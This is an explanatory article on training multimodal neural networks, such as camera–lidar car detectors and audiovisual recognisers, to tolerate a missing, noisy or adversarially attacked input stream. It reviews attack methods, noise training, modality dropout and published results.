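# Training multimodal networks to tolerate one corrupted or adversarial input stream

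## What it means to tolerate one bad input stream

A multimodal network is a neural network that combines several kinds of data to produce a single answer. A self-driving car may combine camera images with distance measurements, and a speech recogniser may combine the sound of a voice with video of the speaker's lips. Each kind of input is called a stream, or modality. Any stream can go wrong, for example, when mud covers a lens, a microphone cuts out, or an attacker alters an image so that the network misreads it. Researchers in multimodal robustness study whether training can keep the network's answer correct when one stream is faulty, and how much of that protection remains when an attacker designs the fault.

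### Encoders and fusion

A car detector, for example, might draw a box around every car ahead using two streams. A camera supplies a colour image, and a lidar, which measures distance with laser beams, supplies a cloud of points in three dimensions. The sensors have different weaknesses. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a review of fusion methods for vehicles, rates the camera as poor in rain and middling at night, and the lidar as middling in rain and good at night. Both do poorly in fog.

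An encoder is the part of the network that turns one stream into features, which are numbers that summarise what the stream contains. Fusion is the step that combines the streams. Wei and colleagues describe three designs that use the same parts in a different order. Write E for an encoder, G for the fusion step and H for the decoder, the last part of the network, which turns features into boxes:

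- Early fusion: H(E(G(camera, lidar)))
- Middle fusion: H(G(E(camera), E(lidar)))
- Late fusion: G(H(E(camera)), H(E(lidar)))

In early fusion, the network joins the raw inputs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, built an early-fusion detector by projecting the lidar points onto the camera image and storing the result as two extra channels beside red, green and blue, so that one encoder processes all five. In middle fusion, each sensor has its own encoder and the network joins the features; Wei and colleagues call this the most widely used approach. Late fusion runs two complete detectors and merges their boxes at the end. Papers use these labels differently. Wang and colleagues use "late fusion" for a network that joins the features of two encoders before a shared final stage, which is middle fusion by the definitions above.

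If one sensor breaks, a late-fusion detector can carry on with the other stream because each half is a working detector, which is an advantage according to *DecoratingFusion* (2025). The drawback, according to the survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), is that late fusion cannot use finer links between the streams, such as a faint outline in the image that coincides with a few lidar points. Late fusion is also not necessarily the safest design against manipulation. If the merging rule averages the two detectors' scores, a high-scoring wrong detection from the camera side still affects the result, and may outweigh a low-scoring correct one from the lidar side.

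### Four faults, from easier to harder

The mildest fault is a missing stream, for example when a camera cable comes loose and the detector receives a black image. The network has lost information, but nothing in the input is misleading, and the loss is easy to recognise.

Random corruption is harder, because the stream still delivers data but some of it is false. Examples include noise, blur, stray lidar points and most of the faults tested in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026). Zhou, Wu and colleagues applied eight kinds of blur and lens distortion to the images and, separately, shifted, added or deleted radar points, always leaving the other sensor intact. They call these attacks, and some do have a hostile origin, since sound waves aimed at a camera's stabiliser can blur its pictures. But the blur is closer to corruption than to the attacks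 described below, because it follows a fixed procedure with adjustable severity and isn't computed from the network's parameters.

The results from Zhou and colleagues also show that robustness to corruption is easy to misread. The detector CRN lost about a quarter of its average precision under the heaviest median blur (from 0.473 to 0.353). In a separate evaluation, it lost under 3 per cent when 70 per cent of the radar points were missing (from 0.575 to 0.559). Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how heavily these networks rely on the camera and how much radar data they filter out or give little weight. A network that hardly uses a stream will survive that stream's failure, so its survival is little evidence that it can correct errors.

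In a single-source attack, an attacker searches for the most damaging change to one stream while the other streams stay intact. In an all-source attack, the attacker searches for the most damaging coordinated change to every stream at once. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) focus on the single-source case in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, arguing that several sensors rarely fail together, particularly when nothing physically couples them. This is reasonable for faults inside the sensors but less reassuring for objects on the road, which every sensor observes. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a 3D-printed object that fools camera and lidar together, and a later study in which a single object targets camera, lidar and radar. Such an object may leave the model with no intact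 stream.

The order of difficulty is only a rule of thumb for a missing stream. An attack of a given size is always at least as damaging as random noise of that size, and an attack on both sensors is at least as damaging as an attack on one if the limit for each sensor stays the same. But an attacker limited to tiny changes to an image cannot black it out, so a detector could in principle withstand the attack and still fail when the camera stops working.

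### How an attacker finds the worst change

Yang and colleagues write the single-source attack as an optimisation problem:

maximise L(f(xᵢ + δ, x₋ᵢ), y) over δ, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here f is the network, xᵢ is the stream under attack (say, the camera image), x₋ᵢ is all the other streams, and y is the right answer. The loss, L, measures how wrong the output is. Ordinary training adjusts the network to lower the loss, while the attacker adjusts δ, the change to the image, to raise it. Because the formula includes x₋ᵢ, the attacker picks the image change that works best given the other inputs, such as a particular lidar reading. This generous assumption about what the attacker knows is deliberate, because the aim is to measure the worst case.

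The condition ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε is the norm limit. Without it the attacker could swap the photograph for a picture of an empty road. Most of these experiments set p to infinity, which means that no single value in the input may move by more than ε, though all of them may move at once. On their driving task Yang and colleagues let each value move by 16/256, or a sixteenth of the full range. Lidar needs its own limit. Wang and colleagues measure changes to the image in colour intensity and shifts of lidar points in metres, and they warn that the two are not comparable, so it makes no sense to ask whether a camera attack and a lidar attack are "equally strong". Their version of the formula lets the attacker touch any chosen set of sensors, each within its own limit, and covers the all-source attack as well. (In a budget-split attack, by contrast, the attacker has one total amount of change to divide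 between streams.)

To solve the problem, even roughly, the attacker uses the gradient: for each input value, the direction in which a small move would raise the loss, and how steeply. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the cheapest method, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. It computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction:

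δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Their explanation is that such small changes do so much harm because their effects add up. Suppose a score is the sum of a million input values, each multiplied by a weight of size 0.001, and the attacker can change each value by 0.01. If every change pushes the score in the harmful direction, the score shifts by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10. If the changes go up or down at random, they mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.01, a thousand times less. Real networks are not plain sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like sums for the same effect to appear.

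This arithmetic also explains why training on random noise does little to prepare a network for an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues measured an error rate of 89.4 per cent on FGSM images for a network that reads handwritten digits. Training with random noise under the same limit made little difference, leaving the error rate at 86.2 per cent with one kind of noise and 90.4 per cent with another. Training on FGSM images reduced it to 17.9 per cent.

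Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of FGSM's single large one, which can miss the worst point. It recomputes the gradient after each step, and if the altered input is outside the norm limit, it moves the input to the nearest allowed point (the "projection"). In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based method would do much better, and PGD became a standard test. They conceded that there might be rare, much worse points that the search never finds. Surviving PGD is therefore good evidence of robustness, but it does not prove that no change within the limit can alter the prediction (such a proof is called a certificate).

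Both methods need the network's gradients. An attacker without access to them can try a transfer attack by computing the change on a substitute network and hoping that it also works on the target. For a fusion model, the natural substitute is a camera-only network, because the attacker then doesn't need to know the lidar reading or how the streams combine. Transfer attacks are usually weaker than direct ones. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, kept 46 per cent accuracy under the strongest direct attack they tried and more than 64 per cent under transfer attacks. Those were notable scores in 2017, and the gap between them shows why a claim of robustness is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of attack was used to test it.

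An adaptive attack, at the other extreme, is one the attacker computes with full knowledge of the defence. Suppose an engineer adds a module to the car detector that reduces the weight of whichever sensor looks suspicious. An attacker who computes the attack on the detector alone doesn't account for this module, whereas an adaptive attacker follows the gradient through both to find image changes that produce wrong boxes despite it. Yang and colleagues used adaptive attacks for their main results. A defence tested only against transfer attacks still needs to be tested against adaptive ones.

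Adversarial training turns the attack into teaching material. Mądry and colleagues write it as two nested problems, with θ for the network's adjustable parameters:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner problem is to find the attack, and the outer problem is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. Each round of training generates new attacks against the current network and then updates its parameters on the results. This method multiplies the computing time and usually lowers clean accuracy (performance on unaltered inputs), and Mądry and colleagues found that it needs much larger networks. It prepares the network only for the kind of change allowed in the training attack. With fusion, the designer must also choose which streams to attack during training.

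### Two ways to keep score

This line of work rests on the expectation that a network should be able to use a good input stream to correct a bad one. A car that appears in the camera image usually appears in the lidar cloud too, so if somebody tampers with the image, the lidar still registers the car. Yang and colleagues started from a three-stream version of this idea, in which two clean streams should make up for an attacked one, at least compared with a single-stream network under the same attack. The idea assumes that each stream carries the answer and that the network has learned to use this redundancy. Having only two sensors makes the problem harder, because a disagreement between them is not enough to identify the wrong one.

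Whether an experiment supports the expectation depends on the baseline the fusion network is compared with. The same-attack baseline is a single-stream model under the same attack. For example, if the attacker alters the image, the fusion detector is compared with a camera-only detector whose image the attacker also alters. This comparison measures whether adding lidar helped. The leave-out baseline is a model trained without the attacked stream, here a lidar-only detector, which an attack on the image cannot affect. This comparison measures whether discarding the camera would have worked better than fusing it with lidar.

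One network can win the same-attack comparison and lose the leave-out comparison. The following accuracies are invented:

| Detector | No attack | Camera attacked | Lidar attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Lidar only | 70% | 70% | 10% |
| Fusion of both | 90% | 40% | 50% |

When the attacker alters the camera image, the fusion network scores 40 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the camera-only detector and 70 per cent for the lidar-only detector. The fusion network received the same clean lidar data as the lidar-only detector but scored 30 points lower, so the altered image caused errors that lidar alone would have avoided. A paper will therefore correctly conclude either that fusion improves robustness or that one bad stream can overwhelm a good one, depending on whether it compares fusion with the camera-only or the lidar-only detector.

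The camera can still be worth keeping even when fusion scores below the leave-out baseline. Yang and colleagues call their leave-out model an oracle, because choosing it requires knowing in advance which stream the attacker will pick. In the invented table, an attacker who can choose the sensor can push either single-sensor detector down to 10 per cent, while fusion never falls below 40. If only the camera is ever at risk, fusion still has the better average as long as attacks affect fewer than 40 per cent of the images. The leave-out score is better treated as a target, the score the network could have achieved by recognising the bad stream and ignoring it.

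How hard that target is to meet depends on the sensors. Wang and colleagues report clean scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.322 for their camera-only detector, 0.238 for lidar only and 0.361 for early fusion. The fusion detector can therefore lose 0.123, about a third of its score, to an attack on the image before it does worse than the lidar-only detector, but it can lose only 0.039 to an attack on the lidar before it does worse than the camera-only one.

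## A car detector trained on random noise in one sensor

Random noise is a milder test than a deliberate attack, but it is simple enough to analyse exactly in a small model. Kim and Ghosh (2019) used such a model in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* to show how a network with two good streams can fail when one becomes noisy. They then based a training method on this analysis and tested it on a car detector.

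### Many perfect solutions

Suppose the quantity to predict, y, depends on three hidden features:

y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃

The camera carries z₁ and z₃, and the lidar carries z₂ and z₃. Kim and Ghosh suggest thinking of z₁ as colour, z₂ as depth and z₃ as whatever identifies something as an object. Colour and depth are complementary information because each is in only one stream, while z₃ is redundant because it is in both.

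The fusion model is a weighted sum of everything it receives, and it receives z₃ twice:

prediction = (β₁z₁ + g₁z₃) + (β₂z₂ + g₂z₃)

The weight g₁ applies to the camera's copy of z₃ and g₂ to the lidar's. On clean data the two copies are identical, so the prediction is right whenever g₁ + g₂ = β₃. If β₃ is 4, for example, weights of 2 and 2, 3 and 1, or 0 and 4 all give zero error on clean data.

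Noise can. If g₁ is close to zero, the model takes nearly all of its shared information from the lidar. Camera noise then does little harm, while lidar noise goes almost undiminished into the prediction. The inputs are redundant, but the model isn't using the redundancy. (Kim and Ghosh note that the standard least-squares solution happens to split the weight evenly. As the next example shows, that isn't always the best split either.)

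### Balancing the two sensors

Let the noise in each input have zero mean and variance σ², and let all the noise terms be independent. The expected squared error is then easy to write down, because independent errors add up after each is multiplied by its squared weight:

- Noise in the camera: σ²(β₁² + g₁²)
- Noise in the lidar: σ²(β₂² + g₂²)

Kim and Ghosh propose training the model to reduce the larger of the two. They call this the MAXSSN loss, for maximum single source noise. For any number of streams and any ordinary loss L, it is

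MAXSSN = maxᵢ L(y, f(xᵢ + εᵢ, x₋ᵢ))

where εᵢ is random noise in stream i. The formula looks like the one for a single-source attack, but the maximum runs only over the choice of stream. Nobody searches for the most harmful noise.

Take β₁ = 1, β₂ = 3, β₃ = 4 and unit noise. The lidar's private feature therefore matters more than the camera's.

| Shared weight (camera, lidar) | Loss, camera noisy | Loss, lidar noisy | MAXSSN | Loss, both noisy |
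|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 5 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| 3, 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 4, 0 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 26 |

With an even split, the model is more vulnerable to noise in the lidar, since it already depends on the lidar for z₂. Giving the camera three quarters of the shared weight brings both losses to 10, and no other split has a lower maximum loss. In general, the camera's best share is ½(1 + (β₂² − β₁²)/β₃²). If the lidar's private weight β₂ satisfies β₂² ≥ β₁² + β₃², no useful split makes the losses equal, and it is best to take all the shared information from the camera.

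The last column of the table shows why training on noise in both sensors at once gives a different answer. The errors add, so training minimises β₁² + β₂² + g₁² + g₂². The first two terms are fixed, and g₁ and g₂ have a fixed total, so the sum is smallest when g₁ and g₂ are equal. All-source training therefore gives the even split however unequal the private weights are. Compared with the special loss, this lowers the combined loss from 20 to 18 but raises the worst single-sensor loss from 10 to 13. If the private weights are equal, the even split minimises both losses and the special loss has no advantage.

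A balanced model still doesn't ignore a bad sensor. Suppose the three hidden features are uncorrelated, with zero mean and unit variance. A lidar-only model with weights β₂ and β₃ lacks only z₁ and has a loss of 1, while the matching camera-only model lacks z₂ and has a loss of 9. The balanced fusion model has a loss of 10 whichever sensor is noisy, so it fails the leave-out comparison both times, and badly when the camera is noisy. It easily passes the same-noise comparison, because either single-sensor model has a loss of 26 when its own sensor is noisy. Kim and Ghosh make neither comparison. The weak leave-out result follows from their set-up, in which the weights must fit clean data exactly and can't change when noise is added.

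### Training the whole detector

In a deep network nobody can point to the weights that handle shared information. Kim and Ghosh instead train on noisy examples, alternating them with clean ones to protect clean accuracy. Their algorithm TRAINSSN works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training scenes and make two versions, one with noise only in the camera images and one with noise only in the lidar points.
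2. Run both versions through the network and compute the loss for each.
3. Update the network using only the version with the larger loss.
4. Use a clean batch for the next update, then start again.

A variant that needs less computation, TRAINSSNALT, skips the comparison and cycles through camera noise, clean data, lidar noise and clean data again. The control method, TRAINASN, alternates clean batches with batches that have noise in both sensors. The linear analysis motivates these algorithms but doesn't prove that they work. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) asked why TRAINSSNALT should succeed when it ignores the maximum, and found no proof of convergence or bound on the loss in the reply.

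Kim and Ghosh also changed the fusion step. In a middle-fusion detector, each encoder produces a stack of maps called channels, each showing where one learned feature appears in the scene. Mean fusion averages each camera channel with the lidar channel of the same number, which makes sense only if the two channels represent similar features.

Their alternative, the latent ensemble layer, stacks all channels from both sensors. Each output channel is a learned weighted sum of the stack, with the same weights at every position and any negative results set to zero. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes many of them towards zero, so each output mixes only a few inputs. A feature that only the lidar can measure may then pass through without being averaged with an unrelated camera feature. The same reviewer thought this reasonable but not very new, since it amounts to concatenation followed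 by a standard convolution.

### What happened on KITTI

Kim and Ghosh used 3,712 frames for training and 3,769 for validation from KITTI, a public set of street scenes recorded by cameras and lidar on a car. The detector, AVOD, uses the camera image and a bird's-eye view of the lidar points to propose regions, then draws three-dimensional boxes. They scored it on cars only.

The noise was heavy, with a standard deviation of about 191 on the images' 0 to 255 scale and a typical shift of 0.15 metres in each lidar coordinate. Kim and Ghosh repeated every noisy evaluation with five random draws of noise and averaged the scores. Their confidence intervals therefore measure variation between noise draws and give little information about how much the results would change if they retrained the detector.

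Their main measure, which they call minAP, is the detector's average precision with the worse of the two sensors noisy. These are the scores for three-dimensional detection of the easiest cars, out of 100:

| Fusion step | Clean training | TRAINASN (both sensors) | TRAINSSN | TRAINSSNALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 47.41 | 61.53 | 71.65 | 71.66 |
| Latent ensemble layer | 61.97 | 74.24 | 68.16 | 68.63 |
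| Concatenation | 31.23 | 68.21 | 64.39 | 44.25 |

The first row is the paper's best evidence. Without noise training, the mean-fusion detector scored 76.41 on clean data, about 74 with one sensor noisy and 47 with the other noisy. It depended much more on one sensor than the other, as can happen in the linear model, but Kim and Ghosh don't report which sensor's noise caused the larger drop. TRAINSSN reduced the gap between the two noisy-sensor scores from 26.70 points to 3.71 and raised the worst score by 24 points.

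The other two rows fit the theory less well. All-source noise gave the best result on easy cars with both the latent ensemble layer and concatenation, which is the fusion step that the linear model assumes. (For the concatenation row, Kim and Ghosh trained on clean data first and then adjusted only the later layers.) On moderately difficult cars, TRAINSSN again scored higher, but only slightly, with 60.39 to 58.25 for the ensemble layer and 55.12 to 54.50 for concatenation.

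The first row also contains a result that can't happen in the linear model. When Kim and Ghosh put noise in both sensors, the mean-fusion detector trained with TRAINSSN scored 69.33, while the one given all-source training, which is meant for this case, scored 61.26. Kim and Ghosh attribute this to a combination of corrupted features and the limits of the mean layer. If they are right, some of TRAINSSN's lead in the first row probably comes from all-source training working badly with mean fusion, rather than from a better balance between sensors.

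A second kind of corruption gave clearer evidence. Kim and Ghosh kept only 16 of the lidar's 64 lasers, or blacked out three of every four lines in the image, and trained the ensemble-layer detector on the same corruption. Its worst-sensor score on easy cars was 61.70 with clean training, 65.74 with all-source training and 73.33 with TRAINSSN. TRAINSSN also scored highest on the harder cars.

The paper shows that noise training helps a fusion detector, but it has no camera-only or lidar-only results to compare the scores with.

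### Was clean accuracy preserved?

Kim and Ghosh say in their abstract that both the algorithms and the new layer preserve performance on clean data. For mean fusion with TRAINSSN, this holds at two of the three difficulty levels. The three-dimensional score went from 76.41 to 76.28 on easy cars and from 66.86 to 66.51 on hard ones. On moderate cars, it fell from 72.74 to 67.10, and the bird's-eye-view score, which measures only where the boxes lie on the ground, fell from 86.49 to 79.60. The paper's text mentions only the bird's-eye-view drop and calls it small. Another NeurIPS reviewer reasonably objected that losses of about 5 and 7 points are evident.

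However, the size of the drop is hard to interpret because of how KITTI computed average precision. Recall is the share of real cars that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. KITTI took the best precision available at each of eleven levels of recall, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, and averaged the eleven values. A detector that never reaches a given level gets zero for it, so each level is worth up to 9.1 points. *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2019) pointed out that a single correct detection could earn the full 9.1. It proposed averaging over forty levels instead, which KITTI adopted on 8 October 2019, according to *MonoSIM* (2022).

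Kim and Ghosh's scores probably come from the older method. If so, a detector with about 62 per cent precision at one of the recall levels could lose 5.6 points at once if its recall slipped from just above that level to just below it. The published scores look consistent with such steps. Kim and Ghosh trained four mean-fusion detectors from scratch, and on moderate cars two of them have clean bird's-eye scores between 86 and 87 and the other two between 79 and 80. So clean performance on moderate cars did fall, but perhaps by much less than the scores did. In the table above, the 6-point lead of all-source noise with the ensemble layer could also be a single step, but the 24-point gain from TRAINSSN with mean fusion is too large to be one.

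An appendix experiment came closer to the abstract's claim. Kim and Ghosh trained the mean-fusion detector on clean data, froze its encoders, and ran TRAINSSNALT on the remaining layers. The clean score on moderate cars was almost unchanged at 71.99, but the worst-sensor score was 56.20, compared with 62.14 for TRAINSSN on the whole network.

### From random noise to attacks

All of these experiments used random noise or missing lines and lasers. Kim and Ghosh did analyse deliberate attacks, but only on paper, for a linear classifier with the same three hidden features. The attacker uses the fast gradient sign method with limit ε, which finds the true worst case for a linear model. The damage now grows with the plain sizes of the weights and not with their squares:

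- Attack on the camera: ε(|β₁| + |g₁|)
- Attack on the lidar: ε(|β₂| + |g₂|)

With sizes 1, 3 and 4 and ε = 1, the even split gives damage of 3 and 5 for attacks on one sensor. Putting three quarters of the shared weight on the camera gives 4 and 4, again the lowest possible worst case. An attack on both sensors does damage of 8 under any split without negative weights. Kim and Ghosh conclude that when the private parts are fairly well balanced, ordinary adversarial training against all-source attacks defends equally well against single-source ones.

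The proof does not fully support that conclusion, because it shows only that all-source training allows a good solution, not that training is likely to find it. All-source training doesn't favor any of the splits, so it may arrive at the best one, with a worst case of 4. It may just as well arrive at the even split, with a worst case of 5, or put all the shared weight on the lidar, with a worst case of 7.

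Later experiments with real attacks were discouraging. Yang and colleagues put the latent ensemble layer into a three-stream detector and trained it on single-source attacks. Its precision on cars still fell from 71.4 to between 3.95 and 9.39 when they attacked one stream. Wang and colleagues found that adversarial training on one sensor often made a detector less robust, even to attacks on that sensor.

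### Lopsided networks since 2019

The NeurIPS meta-review called the paper borderline and questioned whether the method would generalise beyond two sources, but later work supports the paper's account of the problem. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2023) found that the leading fusion detectors relied so heavily on lidar that they tended to fail whenever it did, and that adding the camera brought only a marginal improvement. The 2022 preprint of that study proposes the leave-out baseline as a minimum standard for a detector with one broken sensor. It argues that if fusion methods can't meet this standard, engineers should run two separate networks and merge their outputs.

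*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (2023) reports a more favorable result for fusion, which was more resistant to corruption than single-sensor detection. But the fusion models that were more robust to damaged images tended to be less robust to damaged point clouds. The linear model has the same trade-off, since any shared weight taken from one sensor must go to the other. The study's data augmentation methods, which add altered examples to the training set, gave little extra robustness.

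Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, extended the analysis to networks with nonlinear encoders and a linear final layer. They derive a size of attack on one stream that the network is certain to survive:

guaranteed size = (lead of the right answer over its closest rival) / (c × τ)

Here c measures the weight the final layer puts on that stream's evidence, and τ measures how fast the evidence can change as the input changes. The lead is the same whichever stream the attacker picks, so the guarantee is weakest for the stream with the largest c × τ. Balancing the weights is not enough if one encoder is much more sensitive than the other. Training can also make the imbalance worse, because a network that already does well with one stream learns little from the rest. In tests on video clips with sound, attacks on the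 sound did more damage than attacks of the same numerical size on the picture, under ordinary training and under three robust training methods.

Kim and Ghosh assumed that shared and private information were cleanly divided, but they had to train without knowing where the division lay. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes a way to learn it. One part of the training pulls the camera's and lidar's shared features together, and another keeps the private features distinct from them. Three fusion modules then specialise, one for a damaged camera, one for a damaged lidar, and one for damage to both. The design relies on the observation that the shared features from the two sensors don't always fail together.

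*SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that the usual camera–lidar designs still perform substantially worse when either stream is missing, corrupted or noisy. *SARFusion* (2026) criticizes many robust fusion methods for preparing for a list of corruptions fixed in advance. The criticism also applies to Kim and Ghosh, who tested each detector on the kind of damage it had trained on.

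## Training with streams removed, and rebuilding the missing one

Training on a fixed list of faults is risky when the real fault may not be on the list, but it makes more sense for a missing stream, which looks much the same every time. A dead microphone delivers silence whatever the speaker says, so engineers can reproduce the fault exactly. Modality dropout does this by hiding whole streams at random during training. Reconstruction, a more elaborate approach, trains the network to predict the missing stream's features from the remaining streams.

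### Hiding streams at random

*ModDrop* (Neverova, Wolf and colleagues, 2015) introduced modality dropout for a network that recognises gestures. The network has four input streams: video of the left hand, video of the right hand, the positions of the upper-body joints, and audio of the matching phrase people spoke as they gestured.

Ideally, training would reduce the network's loss for every possible combination of streams. Four streams have 16 combinations and each further stream doubles the number, so Neverova and colleagues sample them instead. For each training example they draw a 0 or a 1 for every stream and multiply:

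network input = (δ₁x₁, δ₂x₂, …, δₖxₖ), where each δ is 0 with probability q

They set q to 10 per cent after testing different values on validation data. With four streams, this leaves about 66 per cent of training examples complete, while 29 per cent lack one stream and 5 per cent lack two or more.

Zero is a sensible replacement for a hidden stream because Neverova and colleagues first rescale every input to have a mean of zero. The hidden stream therefore looks like an average one and adds nothing to the weighted sums in the next layer. They also train each stream's encoder separately before fusion and initialize the fusion layers to average the separate predictions, so the remaining streams already form a working classifier when the mask hides one.

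To find out what the mask does to the weights, they analysed a network with a single layer. The average training loss comes out as roughly

p × (ordinary loss) − c × Σ (wᵢxᵢ)(wⱼxⱼ)

where p is 1 − q, c is positive, and the sum runs over pairs of inputs from different streams. If two inputs are unrelated, their products average out to zero and the mask has little effect on them. If they rise and fall together, the loss is lower when their weights have the same sign. Modality dropout therefore rewards the network for taking redundant information from both streams, where ordinary training is indifferent to which copy it uses.

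### The gesture experiment

Neverova and colleagues tested the method on 20 Italian gestures from the ChaLearn 2014 challenge, with sound added from the previous year's recordings. (Their team won the challenge, but with an earlier version that didn't use ModDrop.) Both networks in the comparison trained with ordinary dropout, which hides individual input values. These are the accuracies in per cent:

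| Stream removed at test time | Without ModDrop | With ModDrop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.77 | 96.81 |
| Left-hand video | 89.09 | 91.87 |
| Right-hand video | 81.25 | 85.36 |
| Both hand videos | 53.13 | 73.28 |
| Joint positions | 38.41 | 92.82 |
| Sound | 84.10 | 92.59 |

Without ModDrop, the network's accuracy fell sharply when the joint positions were missing, because its training had always included them. The remaining streams contained enough information for nearly 93 per cent accuracy. Training with ModDrop fixed this and did not reduce accuracy on complete data.

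The gains on noisy streams were much smaller. When half the values in the joint positions were noisy, ModDrop raised accuracy from 93.31 to 94.28 per cent. The network already tolerated this noise, which left little room for improvement, but the result is not evidence that the benefits of training with missing streams carry over to corrupted ones.

The paper's results also allow a rough comparison between the ModDrop network with a stream removed and networks that never used that stream. The scores are Jaccard indices, the number of frames where the predicted and true gestures overlap divided by the number that either one covers. With the sound removed, the ModDrop network scored 0.854, almost as much as the 0.859 of a network that had only pose and video. With both hand videos removed, it scored 0.680, far below the 0.827 of a network that used only joint positions, even though it still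 had the sound. A likely reason is that the mask hides each hand independently, so both disappear together in only one training example in a hundred. If streams tend to fail together, as two cameras on one power supply might, training should include those joint failures.

Neverova and colleagues ran a simpler test on handwritten digits, cutting each image into quarters and treating each quarter as a stream. Training with streams removed lowered the error rate from 68.03 to 24.88 per cent when three quarters were hidden, and from 10.74 to 2.30 per cent when one was hidden. The error rate on whole digits stayed at 1.02 per cent.

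### What to put in place of the hidden stream

Instead of replacing a stream with zeros, training can scale both streams down or replace one with noise. Chumachenko, Iosifidis and Gabbouj (2022) describe both methods in *Self-attention fusion for audiovisual emotion recognition with incomplete data*, for a network that recognises emotions from faces and voices. "Soft" dropout draws a random number α between 0 and 1, then multiplies one stream by α and the other by 1 − α. Both streams remain, but the network can't rely on either always being at full strength. The noise variant replaces a stream with random numbers of mean zero and variance one, similar to the output of a sensor that still transmits but no longer measures anything. Chumachenko and colleagues report that modality dropout greatly improved results when a stream was missing or noisy, and also improved them when both streams were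 intact.

Transformers offer more ways to handle a missing stream. A transformer divides each stream into tokens, which are vectors standing for a patch of an image or a piece of a word, and attention weights determine how much each token draws on the others. Engineers can set the weights on a missing stream's tokens to zero, so that the rest of the network doesn't use them. They can also replace the missing stream with learned tokens. *Robust Multimodal Learning via Cross-Modal Proxy Tokens* (Reza, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier methods that learn a separate set of these tokens for each combination of missing streams, typically 16 per stream in every layer. These tokens fill the gap and explicitly signal which streams the network has.

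### Choosing how often to hide a stream

A higher dropout rate prepares the network better for a missing stream but can lower clean accuracy. Kim and Ghosh's linear model shows why. A feature that both camera and lidar carry needs a total weight of 4 in the prediction, and on clean data, a weight of 2 on each copy gives that total. If the lidar is missing, the camera's copy contributes only 2, half of what is needed.

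Now suppose that training hides each sensor in 10 per cent of the examples, and never both at once. The weight on each copy that minimises average squared error is then 2.12, or 2.55 if each sensor is hidden in 30 per cent of the examples. With one sensor missing, the shared feature's total weight is now closer to the correct value of 4, but with both sensors working it is 4.24 or 5.09, which is too high. A deep network can partly avoid this compromise by detecting a block of zeros and responding differently, but real networks still show the trade-off.

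*AffectVerse* (2026) describes a network for recognising emotions. Without modality dropout, the network had its best score on complete data, 64.32 per cent on the IEMOCAP dataset, but lost 5.12 per cent when a stream was missing. A dropout rate of 15 per cent reduced this loss by 63 per cent but lowered the score on complete data by 0.57 per cent. A rate of 30 per cent reduced the loss to 0.66 per cent but lowered the score on complete data by 1.95 per cent.

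The right rate for removing a stream may also differ between streams and change during training. *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that add up the evidence from each stream before choosing a class, so the training signal that reaches every encoder depends only on the total. Suppose there are two classes, the sound alone gives the right one a lead of 4, and the picture encoder has learned nothing. The network assigns the right class a probability of 0.98, and the picture encoder receives only the small signal from the remaining error of 0.02. If training hides the sound, the probability falls to 0.5 and the error is more than 25 times as large.

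Wei and colleagues therefore monitor which stream currently separates the classes better and hide that stream's features more often, adjusting the probability as training proceeds. On VGGSound, a set of video clips chosen for their sounds, ordinary joint training had left the picture encoder worse than one trained alone. Adaptive dropout improved both the picture and sound encoders, as well as the combined prediction. The main aim is better accuracy on complete data, though the method may also help networks tolerate missing streams. Sound can also dominate in speech recognition, and *Negative to Positive Co-learning with Aggressive Modality Dropout* (2025) notes that AV-HuBERT, a model that combines speech with video of the speaker, uses modality dropout for this reason.

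### When training on incomplete data fails

Ma, Ren and colleagues (2022) found in *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?* that simply including incomplete examples in training can worsen performance. They tested ViLT, a transformer that processes image and text in one network, on three tasks. The clearest results come from Food-101, where the network must name one of 101 dishes from a photograph and accompanying text.

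With complete data, the multimodal network was right 91.9 per cent of the time. When only 30 per cent of the test examples had text, its accuracy fell to 65.9 per cent, below the 71.5 per cent of a network trained on images alone. Since accuracy is an average over examples, these figures imply that the multimodal network recognised only about 55 per cent of the photographs without text. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) found the same kind of damage in other image–text models, and linked it both to the lost information and to dependencies between streams that form during training. Models that use attention between the streams to fuse them had some of the largest drops.

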